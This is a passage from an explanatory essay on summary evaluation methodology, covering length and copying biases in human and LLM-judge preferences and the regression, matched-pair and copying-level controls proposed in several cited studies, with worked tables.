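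GLOBAL also lost some of its score, although its summaries were about as long as the references on average. The formula penalises each summary that is longer than its reference but doesn't reward shorter ones, so a system whose summaries vary in length loses points even if their average length matches that of the references.

The team chose α so that the normalised score would no longer correlate with length, and across the 12 systems the correlation fell from about 0.76 to about 0.06. This drop results from how α was chosen, so it can't be evidence that extra length is worthless. If some of the longer summaries were better because they included more, the penalty removed that advantage too.

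The formula also treats the reference length as the right one. A summary meant for readers who haven't seen the headline may need more words. If it adds an important fact from the article that the reference lacks, the penalty rises but the content score doesn't.

### When the extra length is useful

All these length controls may remove a real advantage, because the extra words in a longer summary can include information that readers need. Without a control, though, a summary can be preferred just because it is padded.

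An invented example makes the problem easier to see. System A writes longer summaries than system B, and raters choose between them. Suppose A has three advantages, measured in log-odds:

- 0.2 for clearer writing, which has nothing to do with length
- 0.3 for useful facts in its extra sentences
- 0.3 for filler that raters mistake for thoroughness

So half of A's advantage from length is deserved. Its total advantage is 0.8, which gives it a win rate of 69%. Without the filler, its advantage would be 0.5 and its win rate would be 62%.

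| Method | What it holds fixed | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | Nothing | 69% |
| Regression | Length, in the calculation | 55% |
| Length-matched comparison | Length, in the pairs kept | 55% |
| Cutting only the filler from A's summaries | A's useful content | 62% |

A regression like OpenAI's from 2020 attributes the whole 0.6 to length, because word count is the only property of the summaries it includes, and researchers then report what remains. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) still uses this kind of adjustment with a language model as judge. The paper points out that the method leaves the answers and judgments unchanged and affects only how researchers combine them.

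In this example, the raw rate is seven points too high and the length-controlled preference is seven points too low. Neither figure would change if all the extra length were filler, in which case the right answer would be 55%, or if none of it were, in which case the right answer would be 69%. Researchers could not distinguish these cases by collecting more votes on the same kind of pairs. The two rates still bound the right answer if raters give useful facts the credit they deserve and the regression is accurate. On those assumptions, the fair win rate for OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model in 2020 is between 65% and 70%.

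Matching gives 55% in the table only if the pairs it keeps are otherwise typical, and they may not be. A might write as briefly as B mainly when an article contains little worth reporting, so the matched pairs would leave out the articles where A's thoroughness helps most. Or B might reach A's length mainly by padding, which would make A look better than it usually is. If matching kept 150 of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error would also rise from about 1.5 to 4 percentage points, and a 55% win rate would no longer be clearly different from 50%.

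A could score below 55% on the budget question. Raters are told to ignore the advantage of having more room and to count wasted words against A, so the filler could hurt A more than its clearer writing helps.

Only cutting the filler recovers the 62%, but someone has to decide what is filler. That takes a judgment about the article and its readers, much like the one the raters made. It is easier to check, though, because the editor has to mark particular words, which other people can dispute. Treating length separately, as Liu and colleagues advise, avoids that judgment. Some users want short summaries and others want informative ones, and neither group can tell from a single adjusted score how brevity was weighed against information.

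### Desirability and information mass

The invented example separates useful facts from filler by assumption. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, who are not the team behind *DecipherPref*, tried to make a related division with real answers. They studied language models as judges of chat answers, and proposed that a judge's view of quality combines two parts:

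quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much unpredictable content the answer contains given the question. It usually grows with length.

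They tested the two parts separately, using GPT-4 both to write the answers and to judge them. When they repeated the same answer three times, the information mass stayed the same and the win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers written to be biased, illogical or toxic also lost. Asking for more detail raised both the information mass and the win rate, and asking for concise answers lowered both. They conclude that length affects judgments mainly because longer answers contain more information.

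The repeated answer is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't judging by length alone, but an answer that appears three times is easy to notice. A policy whose training rewards longer output is more likely to restate a point in new words or add a harmless generality. Such additions are harder to notice, and they also change the entropy.

The division does not fit summaries well. Entropy does not distinguish trivial details from important ones, and an invented fact adds information mass just as a true one does. It would be more useful to separate coverage of the source's important content from everything else that extra words add.

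To control for length, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers to each question in five length bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each new answer with the reference from the same band. They also asked people to judge both these matched pairs and ordinary, unmatched ones. The table gives win rates for three styles of answer. The last column is a regression-adjusted rate based on GPT-4's judgments.

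| GPT-4's instructions | People, ordinary pairs | People, matched pairs | GPT-4, adjusted by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

People favoured the two detailed styles in the ordinary pairs. Matching removed about half of that advantage in log-odds, leaving a preference that the length bands don't explain. The regression removed the third style's entire advantage.

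Hu and colleagues criticise the regression because its estimates differ from people's choices in the ordinary pairs by an average of 16 points across the three styles. This test is unfair, because an estimate for equal lengths should differ from judgments of unequal ones. The estimates differ from people's choices in the matched pairs by an average of less than 6 points. The gap for the third style is still 9.5 points, so the choice of control can decide whether a style appears to have any advantage.

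The matched results may also be wrong. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing an answer to a set length may change its quality. If a question needs 50 words, a 900-word reference answer will contain a lot of padding and be easy to beat. Their length bands are also far too wide for short summaries. Nearly all the Reddit and news summaries in OpenAI's experiments and in RoSE would fall into the first band, where a 20-word summary and a 190-word summary count as matched.

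### Why copying is harder to match

Copying can't be measured with a single number the way length can be measured with a word count. Suppose two ten-word summaries each take eight words from the source, one as a single passage and the other as four two-word passages. Both have a fragment coverage of 0.8, but the first has a density of 6.4 and the second 1.6. Researchers who matched these summaries on fragment coverage would be comparing a quotation with something close to a paraphrase.

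Copying is also harder to adjust than length. An editor can often shorten a summary by deleting a clause, but reducing the copying means rewriting sentences, which can introduce errors or make the style better or worse. Some words, such as names and figures, have no good substitute. Copied passages tend to add length, at least in some datasets, so a careful study would have to match summaries on both length and copying. If a length band kept 14% of the articles, as in Fang and colleagues' study, and a band for copying kept a third of those, fewer than 5% would remain.

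BLANC, an automatic score from Vasilyev and colleagues, includes a partial control for copying. It measures how well a summary helps a model guess words hidden in the source sentences, and it can skip any sentence that the summary copies exactly, because the model could read the hidden words from the copy. The rule covers only exact copies, so changing one word avoids it. Human ratings have no equivalent control, because raters can't be made to forget a sentence they have just read in the article.

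The most thorough control comes from research on accuracy. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) suspected that some methods for making summaries more accurate worked only by making them copy more. They sorted a training set into quarters by how much the reference summaries copied and trained a separate model on each. These four models show how accurate a summariser becomes from copying alone, so a new method counts as an improvement only if it is more accurate than they are at the same level of copying.

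One of the datasets was Gigaword, in which a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. Raters judged whether each model's headlines for 200 articles were accurate, with three judgments per headline. Fragment coverage rose from 50% for the most abstractive of the four models to 87% for the most extractive, and accuracy rose from 72% to 89%.

The next table applies this standard to four other systems. Loss Truncation leaves out training examples that the model predicts especially poorly. DAE trains only on words that an automatic check marks as accurate. Ladhak and colleagues' selector takes the headlines from the four control models and picks the most abstractive one that passes an accuracy check. The expected accuracy is a straight-line estimate between the two control models whose levels of copying are closest to the system's.

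| System | Fragment coverage | Accuracy | Expected accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation and DAE were 3 to 4 points more accurate than the ordinary model, but they also copied more, and neither was more accurate than a model trained simply to copy that much. The selector was barely more accurate than the ordinary model but copied much less. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points or more, so the small deficits of Loss Truncation and DAE relative to the model trained to copy as much could be zero, and the selector's advantage is only suggestive.

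Controlling for copying is open to an objection like the one about useful length. A reader who wants a true headline gains as much from a copied one as from an accurate paraphrase, so the accuracy that comes from copying is real. Ladhak and colleagues hold copying fixed to find out whether models have become better at paraphrasing. For deciding which headlines to trust, the uncorrected accuracy is the right measure.

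Researchers also can't hold accuracy fixed just by using copied text. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries from 16 extractive systems and found that 30% could mislead in at least one of five ways. For example, if a summary copies "She was later arrested" but leaves out the sentence before it, the reader may think a different woman was arrested, even though every word comes from the article.

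No published study of preferences appears to have matched summaries on copying. Ladhak and colleagues' models offer a practical way to study its effect because they produce several headlines for the same article with different amounts of copying. When the researchers used raters' judgments to pick the best of the four, 98% of the chosen headlines were accurate at a fragment coverage of only 64%, so accurate paraphrases were usually available. One could pair each paraphrase with an accurate but more extractive headline of the same length and ask new raters which they prefer. This would directly test the 2019 suspicion that raters look for copied text, because neither accuracy nor length would explain a consistent preference for the more extractive headline.
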